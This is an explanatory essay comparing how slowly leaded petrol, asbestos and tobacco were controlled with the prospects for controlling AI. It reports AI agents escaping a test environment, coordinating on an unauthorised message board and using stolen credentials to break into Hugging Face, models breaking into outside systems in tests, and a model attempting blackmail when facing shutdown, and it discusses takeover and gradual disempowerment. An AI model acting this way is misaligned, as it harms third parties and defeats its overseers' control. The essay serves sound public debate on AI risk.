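Even a perfect sample of past hazards would not settle the chance for a particular new one. Laplace's rule assumes that people have no other information about the rate. Laplace used it to estimate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow. From 5,000 years of sunrises, he got odds of about 1.8 million to one, but as Arbital points out, people now know how the solar system works and do not need to treat each sunrise as a fresh trial. Similarly, people know more about a new hazard than the fact that it is a hazard.

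One way to use such knowledge is to divide the eight cases by how quickly the harm appears. The harm from car crashes, air crashes, electric shocks and nuclear explosions is obvious at once. If people controlled all four hazards in time, as the example supposes, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6, or 83 per cent, chance that the next hazard of this kind will be controlled in time. The harm from leaded petrol, asbestos, tobacco and the ozone-thinning chemicals takes years or decades to appear. Only the ozone case counts as timely, so the chance for slow hazards is 2/6, or 33 per cent.

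A gap of 50 points is larger than the effect of any of the three slow cases on the combined record. But each estimate rests on only four cases, and it is easy to find a line that separates successes from failures when the outcomes are known. Someone else could divide the same eight cases by how much money the product made, or by whether its users were addicted to it. Choosing between these divisions requires evidence about what caused the delays.

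## Why did control take so long, and are the same causes at work in AI?

Leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco stayed on sale for so long for much the same reasons. The harm appeared late or was hard to trace to the product, and people who alleged harm had to prove it. The sellers paid for or held much of the research. They had large profits to protect, their victims were scattered, and customers had come to depend on the products. All of these causes are at work in AI to some degree, and profit and dependence look at least as strong as before. The biggest difference is that AI companies discuss their products' dangers, sometimes within weeks of an incident, whereas cigarette companies denied theirs for decades. But a company can disclose a danger without doing much to control it.

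### Harm that appears late

Mesothelioma takes about 40 years to develop, lung cancer appears decades after a smoker's first cigarette, and a child who loses a few IQ points to lead never finds out. Some AI failures are much easier to see. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing ground. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because they needed information for a task. Investigators published a detailed account of the attack the next month, whereas Selikoff had to wait until workers had been exposed to asbestos for twenty years before he could document its harm.

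Other effects of AI would be as hard to trace as those of lead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. A young person who cannot find such a job will not know whether AI was the cause, and economists will have to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed in those years.

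Technology companies already use this kind of uncertainty. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes a court case in March 2026 over whether Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products. The companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame them. The case was not about chatbots, but Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, both build AI.

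The gravest danger, that people lose control of a very capable AI, is different again because it has not happened. Doll and Hill could count patients in 20 hospitals, but people can only guess at the chance of a future catastrophe. Amodei has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on their book's website, and contrast his figure with the standards of bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Engineers can learn from thousands of earlier bridges, but Amodei has no such record, so his estimate could be far too high or far too low.

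An obvious accident may not lead anyone to control a less obvious harm from the same product. The deaths at Bayway interrupted sales of leaded petrol only briefly, because nobody had yet shown that the fuel was slowly poisoning the public. AI companies could likewise learn to contain their agents without addressing slower harms. They may not respond fully to obvious harms either. Gates complained to the New York Times in August 2026 that the industry had once said certain milestones, such as AI escaping its creators' control, would call for more caution, but had then ignored them.

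### The burden of proof

Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, call the 1925 conference in Washington the "one day trial" of leaded petrol. Many experts there warned that it was likely to harm health, but Kehoe's rule treated the fuel as safe until proven harmful. Cigarette companies took the same position in 1954, when they told customers there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1991 an American court struck down most of the asbestos ban because the regulator had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate.

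American law on AI started from a similar position. CBS reported that, as of November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their products for safety. But 38 states had adopted transparency or safety measures by February 2026, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 encouraged companies to share new models with government testers but did not require it, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*.

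The government then acted much faster than the order implied. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The government never took comparable action against cigarettes. Export controls exist mainly to protect national security, so the department did not need the kind of proof the EPA had needed for asbestos. That purpose also makes them poorly suited to slower harms such as lost jobs.

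In an essay that month, Amodei proposed a permanent system in which outside testers would assess AI models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government could block any that present "unacceptable risks", according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Henderson wanted something close to this testing before release for leaded petrol in 1925. However, he wanted the makers to prove their product harmless, whereas Amodei's plan would require an auditor to find an unacceptable risk. Hayhurst's objection to Henderson's rule applies even more strongly to AI than to petrol, because nobody can check a general-purpose system in every possible use.

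### Research in the seller's hands

Ethyl paid for Kehoe's research, the cigarette companies set up their own research committee, and the sponsors of Leroy Gardner's asbestos experiments blocked publication of the results. A company's money does not in itself spoil research, and the most important factor is who decides whether the results are published. Turner Brothers commissioned Doll's asbestos study, and the public learned of the results only because Doll published them against the directors' wishes.

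Before an AI company releases a new model, nobody else can examine it without the company's permission. CBS reported in 2025 that Anthropic had about 60 research teams looking for threats, building safeguards and studying economic effects. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk", partly because they know best how to use their models. Axios also summarised his warning that, with so much money at stake, leaders will be tempted to play down risks and hide the odd behaviour they see in tests.

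Companies also pay for research at universities. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that the technology and tobacco industries had both used grants to look responsible, to influence which questions scientists studied and to find sympathetic academics. Their paper predates ChatGPT, so it is better evidence about the technology industry's past than about AI companies today, but newer critics make similar charges. Mulgan (2026) argues in *The AI distraction playbook* that technology companies like to set up university ethics centres, but never governance centres, because ethics centres occupy bright people who might otherwise work on enforceable rules.

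In *We've been here before!*, Guest (2026) goes further and argues that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, citing the European Environment Agency's case studies of earlier industries. Those cases cannot show this, because the agency chose them for their history of harm. Showing it would take evidence about the AI companies themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic promised $200 million for research on AI's effects on society, and one test will be whether the researchers can publish bad news about Anthropic. If they can, the money will have little in common with the cigarette companies' fund.

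Outside evaluators already publish bad news. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In October it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend). In 1924, by contrast, the Bureau of Mines let Ethyl approve its findings before publication.

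But evaluators depend on the companies for access. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, did not get to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report cited in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A government spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. When an asbestos manufacturer refused to give Selikoff its staff records, he used a trade union's instead, but evaluators have no second source for a model that a company has not released.

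Employees are another source of information, if they feel free to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

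OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The case closely resembles tobacco if the researchers' account is right, but has little to do with it if OpenAI's is, since any company may protect its secrets. At least the public heard both accounts quickly. In the tobacco case, nearly forty years passed between the *Frank Statement* and early 1993, when a producer for the television programme 60 Minutes met Jeffrey Wigand, a former chief scientist at Brown & Williamson. *This is not the first time a sale of CBS caused problems* (2025) recounts that the producer asked Wigand to help interpret secret Philip Morris papers that someone had sent the producer anonymously.

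### Large profits and scattered victims

General Motors expected to earn tens of millions of dollars a year from leaded petrol, while the parents of the children it harmed did not know they had anything to complain about. A company with that much to lose will pay for lawyers and lobbyists, while people with small or unrecognised injuries rarely organise.

Gates believes that money is keeping AI executives quiet. In the interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said that people who understand the technology are "very worried" in private but tell one another not to say so because of "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise". He named nobody, so the claim is hard to check. Amodei made a similar accusation in September, saying "For too long the industry lied" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Both men know the industry well, but their statements are weaker evidence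 than the internal papers that exposed the cigarette companies.

Amodei also said in February 2026, when investors valued his own company, Anthropic, at $380 billion, that it was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher, resigned that month, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". Anthropic later amended one of its core safety principles as competition grew. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

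AI companies are less united than the cigarette companies were in 1953. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political fund that supports AI regulation and opposes funds backed by OpenAI's investors. People worried about AI therefore have a rich ally of a kind that smokers lacked in the 1950s. Anthropic is an imperfect ally because it has its own products to sell, but a split in an industry can help bring a hazard under control whatever the motive. General Motors helped to end leaded petrol when it turned against the fuel to protect its catalytic converters.

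Yudkowsky and Soares use Thomas Midgley to cast doubt on the idea that AI developers have a stronger reason for caution than cigarette makers because an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. Midgley is the subject of the parable for the twelfth chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His own exposure to lead did not make him cautious, and neither did Ronald Fisher's exposure to tobacco. Yudkowsky and Soares note on their website that Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the substance he insisted was safe, and that Fisher, who smoked and disputed the evidence against cigarettes, died of colon cancer, which long-term smokers get 39 per cent more often than non-smokers.

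Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the parallel is incomplete. Midgley and Fisher convinced themselves that a dangerous thing was safe, while several heads of AI companies say openly that their technology could kill everyone. The website offers three guesses about what these executives are thinking: they have grown used to the risk, are too optimistic about solving the problem, or do not deeply believe what they say.

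Competition is a simpler explanation, though Yudkowsky and Soares think it is only a partial one. A developer who expects a rival to build the same thing may see little point in stopping. Elon Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that it was happening whether or not he took part, and that he would "rather be a participant". This cause of delay was much weaker in the older industries. A cigarette company that stopped selling would have lost money to its rivals, but it had no reason to fear that they would make something deadlier.

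### Dependence on the product

Control has gone furthest for leaded petrol, which was the easiest of the three products to give up, and least far for cigarettes, which were the hardest. Asbestos falls in between on both. Three cases are too few to prove that dependence on the products caused this pattern, but it is a plausible explanation.

Businesses are quickly coming to depend on AI. About 300,000 of them used Claude by November 2025, according to CBS, and Claude was then helping to write 90 per cent of Anthropic's code. A company that has replaced its staff with AI cannot easily go back, because the people who knew the work have left. To slow this down, Gates has proposed that governments reserve some jobs for people, either because the work is deeply personal, like caregiving, or because the workers would struggle to find other jobs. He has also proposed a tax on AI use, which would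 make replacing workers more expensive and raise money for those who lose their jobs. Cigarette taxes reduced smoking in much the same way, by making it more expensive, but governments raised them after millions of people were addicted.

### Companies that warn about their own products

After the Bayway deaths, a Standard Oil spokesman told the press that "Nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest", according to The Conversation. AI companies have been far more open. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the month it happened. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. CBS News covered at least one of them on television in *Anthropic model gains access to third-party organization without permission, company says*. Anthropic had earlier published an experiment in which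 Claude, facing a shutdown, tried to blackmail a fictional employee.

On 60 Minutes in November 2025, Amodei urged AI companies to be frank about the risks of their technology. He warned that they could otherwise repeat the behaviour of cigarette and opioid manufacturers, which had not adequately disclosed the harm their products did (Madhyamam's *Anthropic CEO warns AI industry against repeating tobacco and opioid playbook*).

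Kayser-Bril, who writes for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, thinks this openness serves the same purpose as the cigarette companies' denials. Tobacco executives held off regulation by asking for more evidence of present harm. AI executives, he argues, hold it off by talking about future extinction, which makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only AI's makers can handle it. He points out that official American and European papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised its voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI law. Serazio (2026) similarly argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning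 about AI's extraordinary power also advertises it.

The timing fits Kayser-Bril's account, but it fits another explanation equally well. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and officials may have become more worried because AI had become more capable. He also observes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe and never tried the strategy he attributes to AI companies. That could mean AI companies invented a new strategy, or that warning people a product might kill them usually hurts business.

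Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computer science's highest award with Bengio and LeCun, left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. LeCun, who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he is not worried. Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. If the warnings were mainly a sales technique, one would expect LeCun to give them and the academics to be calm.

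Alexander's evidence makes it very unlikely that companies invented the concern, though it does not show that the danger is as great as the researchers think. It also does not refute all of Kayser-Bril's case, because a sincere warning can still be convenient for companies. Khlaaf, for example, argues that Anthropic has paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to the harm that current chatbots can do.

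AI executives also ask governments to regulate them, which cigarette companies did not do in the 1950s. But when Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, LeCun accused it of seeking *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. He said that it wanted governments to regulate freely available AI models "out of existence". Amodei answered such charges in August 2026, saying that Anthropic had supported policies that would slow the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage (Fortune, 2026). The charge can be checked against each proposed law. A law that applies only to the largest developers gives Anthropic no protection from small ones. The British politician Darren Jones wrote in 2026 that the debate ranged from "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype", and that either way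 governments should step in.

Telling people about a danger helps establish the knowledge date, but it does not control the danger. If companies speak up early and governments do nothing, the control lag gets longer. American cigarette packets have carried warnings since 1966, and tens of millions of Americans still smoked decades later. A warning can also protect the seller, because courts may decide that customers knew what they were buying, as South Korea's supreme court did. Anthropic is selling a technology that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says could cause a catastrophe. Admitting this is much better than lying about it, but it does not make the product safer. Amodei seems to accept this, since he now says "we need to slow down" and asks for laws that would bind his own company.

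### What ended the delays

*American Poison*, Technology and Society's review of a book about Alice Hamilton, attributes the end of leaded petrol in the United States to the catalytic converter and notes that other ways of preventing engine knock existed by then. The review omits the EPA's case on health grounds. The alternatives had also existed for about fifty years before a powerful company had a reason to want one.

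Whether AI has a safe substitute depends on what makes it dangerous. If the danger comes from one model, customers can use another, as drivers switched to unleaded petrol. Anthropic's customers lost access to its two best models for less than three weeks in June 2026, during which they could use other models. If any AI above a certain level of ability is dangerous, a safe substitute would have to be less capable, and customers would notice the difference.

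Independent measurement has arrived much earlier for AI than it did for leaded petrol. *Ethyl lead gas history* estimates that fifty years passed before scientific, legal or regulatory challenges to leaded petrol had any influence. METR and the AI Security Institute are examining AI while the industry is still young. Their main weakness is that they need the companies' consent. A law requiring outside tests would remove that need.

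Lawsuits have also come sooner with AI. The American appeals court ruling that helped start the asbestos claims came in 1973, 43 years after Merewether and Price's study. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Florida had sued OpenAI, and Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, had settled claims against it. Courts had also refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, four months after it happened, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

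Lawsuits work best when a particular person or company can show a serious injury. They bankrupted the largest asbestos company, but they would have been little use to a child who had lost three IQ points to leaded petrol. They may also be little use to someone who was never offered a first job because of AI. Lawsuits can also leave an industry intact, as the tobacco settlement of 1998 did.

Internal documents mostly came out too late to speed up control. According to *ETHYL*, a history of the 1920s conflict, nearly all the original papers on leaded petrol stayed out of public view until 2002, when lawyers obtained tens of thousands of them for a court case. By then the United States had banned the fuel for cars. The tobacco papers helped to win the 2006 judgment, but by then American smoking had been falling for decades. Cases such as California's could force AI companies to hand over their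 papers much earlier in the technology's life. Most of what the public knows about these companies' conduct comes from what they, or the evaluators they gave access to, chose to publish. The internal papers would show how much was left out.

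## Would late control be soon enough for AI?

Control of leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco came late, but it still saved many lives. Late control could do the same for some AI harms, such as chatbots that harm children, because a correction that takes twenty years still protects children born later. It would be useless against an AI that people could no longer stop. A slow loss of human influence over the economy and government is harder to judge, because it might leave plenty of time to respond while weakening people's ability to do so. Optimists' main reply is that organisations will adopt AI slowly enough for governments to keep up. They may be right about jobs, but this reply does not cover laboratory accidents or criminal attacks. Asbestos also spread slowly, and governments still did not control it early.

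### Four conditions that let late control work

Late control could work for the three older hazards because four things were true, at least in part:

1. People remained able to act.
2. They could measure the harm and trace it to the product.
3. They could stop the exposure.
4. The hazard did not become more capable or resist removal.

People remained able to act against these hazards. Lead lowered Americans' IQ by an average of 2.6 points, a serious loss, but judges, chemists and officials could still do their jobs. Asbestos companies could delay a ban, but parliaments kept the power to pass one.

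Measuring the harm took much longer, because Needleman needed thousands of milk teeth and Doll needed years of death records. Still, anyone who looked could find the evidence. Stopping exposure was easiest for petrol, because refiners could leave the lead out. Asbestos remains in buildings and addicted smokers keep buying cigarettes, which is partly why both still kill people.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook because nobody expects a mineral to resist control. The tetraethyl lead on sale in 1985 was the same compound that Midgley tested in 1921, so each new study added to what people knew about it. Companies fought to keep it on sale, but the compound itself could not act to prevent controls. Cigarettes met this condition less fully because manufacturers kept changing them, adding filters and selling "light" brands that reassured smokers.

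### Chatbots, children and other gradual harms

Social media is the closest recent precedent for gradual harm from AI, and the systems that choose what its users see are a kind of AI. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay American states up to $17.1 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. The deal cut short a trial over whether the company had hidden or played down harm to children. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Parents and state lawyers were still able to act after Facebook had been running for 22 years.

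Lawsuits against chatbot companies came much sooner. On 14 October 2026, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, observe that many of their claims resemble those Meta had just settled. In the same week Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are still allegations. Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a survey of court records published by an app maker, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October.

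Tracing the harm is harder. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare social media with transport. Investigators can usually tell when a vehicle has failed, and its maker's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

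Lawsuits do not always help settle the question. Two American teenagers accused Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube of designing addictive products, and all four companies settled on confidential terms before opening statements. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, reports that Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner and critic of Snap, thinks Snap feared what its internal documents would reveal. If she is right, the settlement kept some of the best evidence about cause from the public. The tobacco lawsuits did more for public knowledge because they forced companies to release millions of pages of documents.

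People may also be looking for the wrong harm. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), most observers did not foresee how common AI companions would become, or that flattering chatbots could encourage delusions in some users. Many experts had instead predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which had not happened on any large scale.

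Stopping exposure to AI should be easier than it was for asbestos, since a company can change an app on every phone within days. But exposure may continue even after a company goes out of business. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after families sued over teenagers who had killed or harmed themselves. In December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction and that the service would keep running, although the accounts of under-18s would not pass to the new owner.

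AI changes so quickly that a long study may be out of date before it ends. Cigarettes also changed during the fifty years that Doll's team followed British doctors, but smokers were still inhaling the smoke of burning tobacco, so the early findings remained relevant. A study that followed young chatbot users from 2023 and was published in 2033 would describe a product that had disappeared years before. Its maker could say that newer models had fixed the problem, much as asbestos managers blamed the known deaths on old conditions. Late control of chatbots would still be worth having, but a generation of children might be harmed before it came.

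### Gradual harm that weakens the response

Some researchers think gradual harm could end in a disaster as final as a sudden one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A *decisive* risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by an AI far more capable than people. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Most gradual harm would never lead to such a collapse, so it is not accumulative risk.

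Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could probably cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to handle. Late control would have many chances to work, since solving any one problem would make the rest easier to handle. But specialists might measure each problem separately, leaving nobody aware of how close society was to collapse.

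In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power gradually, without a trigger or an attacker. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and governments need people's work. Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to rivals that did not.

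This would undermine people's ability to act, which the older hazards never threatened. The asbestos industry needed workers, and a trade union's records made Selikoff's study possible. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even brutal regimes have depended on human labour. That dependence left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove it.

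The change might also be hard to see. People could grow richer for years while their share of economic decisions shrank, so the usual statistics would look good. It would become harder to reverse too, because employers who expect AI to take over a task have little reason to train anyone to do it, and by the time people wanted the work back, few would know how.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that both accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI and leave out how people would resist it. The history of the older hazards supports this objection, since doctors, unions and lawyers resisted powerful industries and eventually won a good deal. Kulveit and colleagues answer that resistance in one area meets pressure from another. For example, a government that tried to protect jobs would face companies whose growing wealth let them shape both law and public opinion.

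Tobacco companies also had that sort of influence, which delayed control for decades but didn't prevent it. The important question is whether people lose power during the delay. The victims of asbestos and tobacco had as many votes in 1990 as in 1950, and much better evidence. If AI made most workers unnecessary, people would have better evidence every year but less power to act on it. Nobody knows whether AI will go that far, so the theory is a reason to act early on jobs and political influence, but it is much weaker as a forecast.

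### A sudden loss of control

None of the four conditions would hold if people suddenly and permanently lost control of a very capable AI. They could no longer act, they would have had no earlier cases to count, and the AI might copy itself to other computers or work against attempts to shut it down.

Delay also does a different kind of damage. With a chronic poison, doubling the control lag roughly doubles the harm, but control still helps everyone who comes later. With an irreversible disaster, each year of delay is another chance for it to happen. If the chance each year is p and control takes L years, the chance that the disaster comes first is

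1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

Suppose that p is 1 per cent. The chance of disaster is then 7 per cent with a lag of seven years, 19 per cent with the 21-year lag of American leaded petrol, and 50 per cent with the 69-year lag in Britain's response to lung scarring from asbestos. Control has no value once the disaster has happened, so even a long record of successful late corrections is no reason for optimism about this kind of risk.

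That record is equally weak evidence that such a disaster will happen. The three hazards provide evidence about L, the time that governments take to act, but none about p. Leaded petrol had no aims and could not try to escape human control, so the fact that officials tolerated it for decades does not make an AI takeover any more likely, and even a lag of 69 years does no harm if p is zero.

The value of p depends on facts about AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They argue that an AI would have to behave well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it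 down and redesign it long before it controlled anything that mattered. They regard an AI that only pretends to behave well as an engineering problem that better tools for detecting deception will help solve.

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 partly supports the optimists. Its agents misbehaved during a test, people noticed, and investigators published what had happened. But the agents had already broken into another company by then, so a failed test can itself do harm. The optimists' argument also assumes that deception stays detectable as AI becomes more capable, which pessimists dispute.

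Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains that if people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence. The lack of a convincing scenario is therefore poor evidence of safety, but it also leaves pessimists without the kind of evidence that Doll and Hill could offer.

### The reply that AI will spread slowly

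Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have time to respond because inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products are separate stages. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that adoption will take decades. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. An AI mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because engineers could not let unsafe cars learn by crashing.

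Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in their later guide that risks arise when people put AI to use, rather than when they develop it. Employers, regulators and customers would then have many opportunities to step in, even if AI began to improve itself.

Fast early uptake does not refute this. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), but trying a chatbot is a much smaller step than letting it run a hospital. The same paper sets out a stronger objection, that a sufficiently capable AI could speed up its own adoption. Unlike electric motors, it could learn a job as a new employee does, adapt to the way an office already works and solve the problems that had prevented its use.

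Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect slow change, because they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but say that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference in July that the theory holds unless the pattern breaks, for example if AI repeatedly improves itself.

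Slow adoption does not protect people from every harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan apply the slow-adoption argument to jobs but not to misuse, because a criminal need not wait for an organisation to change its habits. They rely on *resilience* against misuse, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA and pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on such measures "underwhelming". Slow adoption does not protect against laboratory accidents either, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any customer had used them.

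Asbestos is a harder case for this reply than electricity. Canada's first white asbestos mine opened in 1879, and British industry used asbestos most heavily between 1950 and 1980. Britain therefore had about seventy years to act before exposure peaked, but the rules it made in that time covered only a small part of the workforce. Slow adoption gives people time to control a hazard, but they still need a reason to use that time. It can also make control harder, because more businesses come to depend on the product every year.

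Other optimists rely more on effort than on time. They see safety as a part of progress that engineers and institutions achieve by looking for dangers and fixing them. Early cars had no seat belts, and some early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation. Companies now test drugs before selling them, and engineers have tested self-driving cars far more thoroughly than anyone tested the first cars. Researchers were checking chatbots for many possible harms while the products were still new. These optimists think people who favour AI should be the first to admit its risks, because the risks are real and because the public will not trust anyone who dismisses them.

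This is good advice, and it avoids the main weakness of late control, because when engineers find a danger before release, people don't have to live through a period of harm before it is controlled. But it gives no reason to think that late control would be enough. It also suits dangers that have a technical solution, which smoking did not. No engineer made a safe cigarette, and the only remedy was for companies to sell fewer.

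Researchers and officials are better equipped than they were in 1925. Even in 1950 Doll and Hill could not interpret an odds ratio, which public health students now learn early. But better science shortens the search for evidence more than the argument about what to do. The European Union has modern methods, yet campaigners estimate that it still takes about twenty years to regulate a hazardous chemical.

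### Control lags and the pace of AI

In 1955, the year Doll published his study of asbestos and lung cancer, the mathematician John von Neumann took comfort in humanity's apparent "ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". Nielsen quotes him and agrees that people have coped surprisingly well so far. But Nielsen thinks this record would be less reassuring if AI became far more capable than people, especially if it created new problems faster.

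AI's abilities are growing very quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. OpenAI reported in the same month that its agents had completed an estimated 46 per cent of one group of research tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Each task would have taken a person two to four hours. These figures measure what AI can do, but its effects on society may come much later, as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

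The harms of AI have no single knowledge date, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a convenient starting point. The table adds the lags for some earlier hazards to that date.

| Earlier lag | Years | Equivalent year for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances in the European Union, from official identification to phase-out | 7 | 2029 |
| Ozone-thinning chemicals, from first warning to treaty | 13 | 2035 |
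| Leaded petrol in the United States, from Patterson's paper | 21 | 2043 |
| Asbestos and lung cancer in Britain | 44 | 2066 |
| Asbestos and lung scarring in Britain | 69 | 2091 |

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is earlier than any date in the table. It may well miss that target, but even a government that moved at the fastest of these speeds would have controls in place in time only if it did.

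Late control is soon enough only if the control lag is shorter than the time between good evidence of a danger and the point at which correction stops working. A chatbot that harms children can be corrected at any time, so a twenty-year lag would allow serious harm but would not prevent correction. With a gradual loss of human influence, the time available depends on how fast AI is adopted. If adoption took thirty years, a response as fast as the American one to leaded petrol would be in time, but one as slow as Britain's to asbestos would not. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators could be too late if adoption were fast enough, and they call its speed a key figure to watch.

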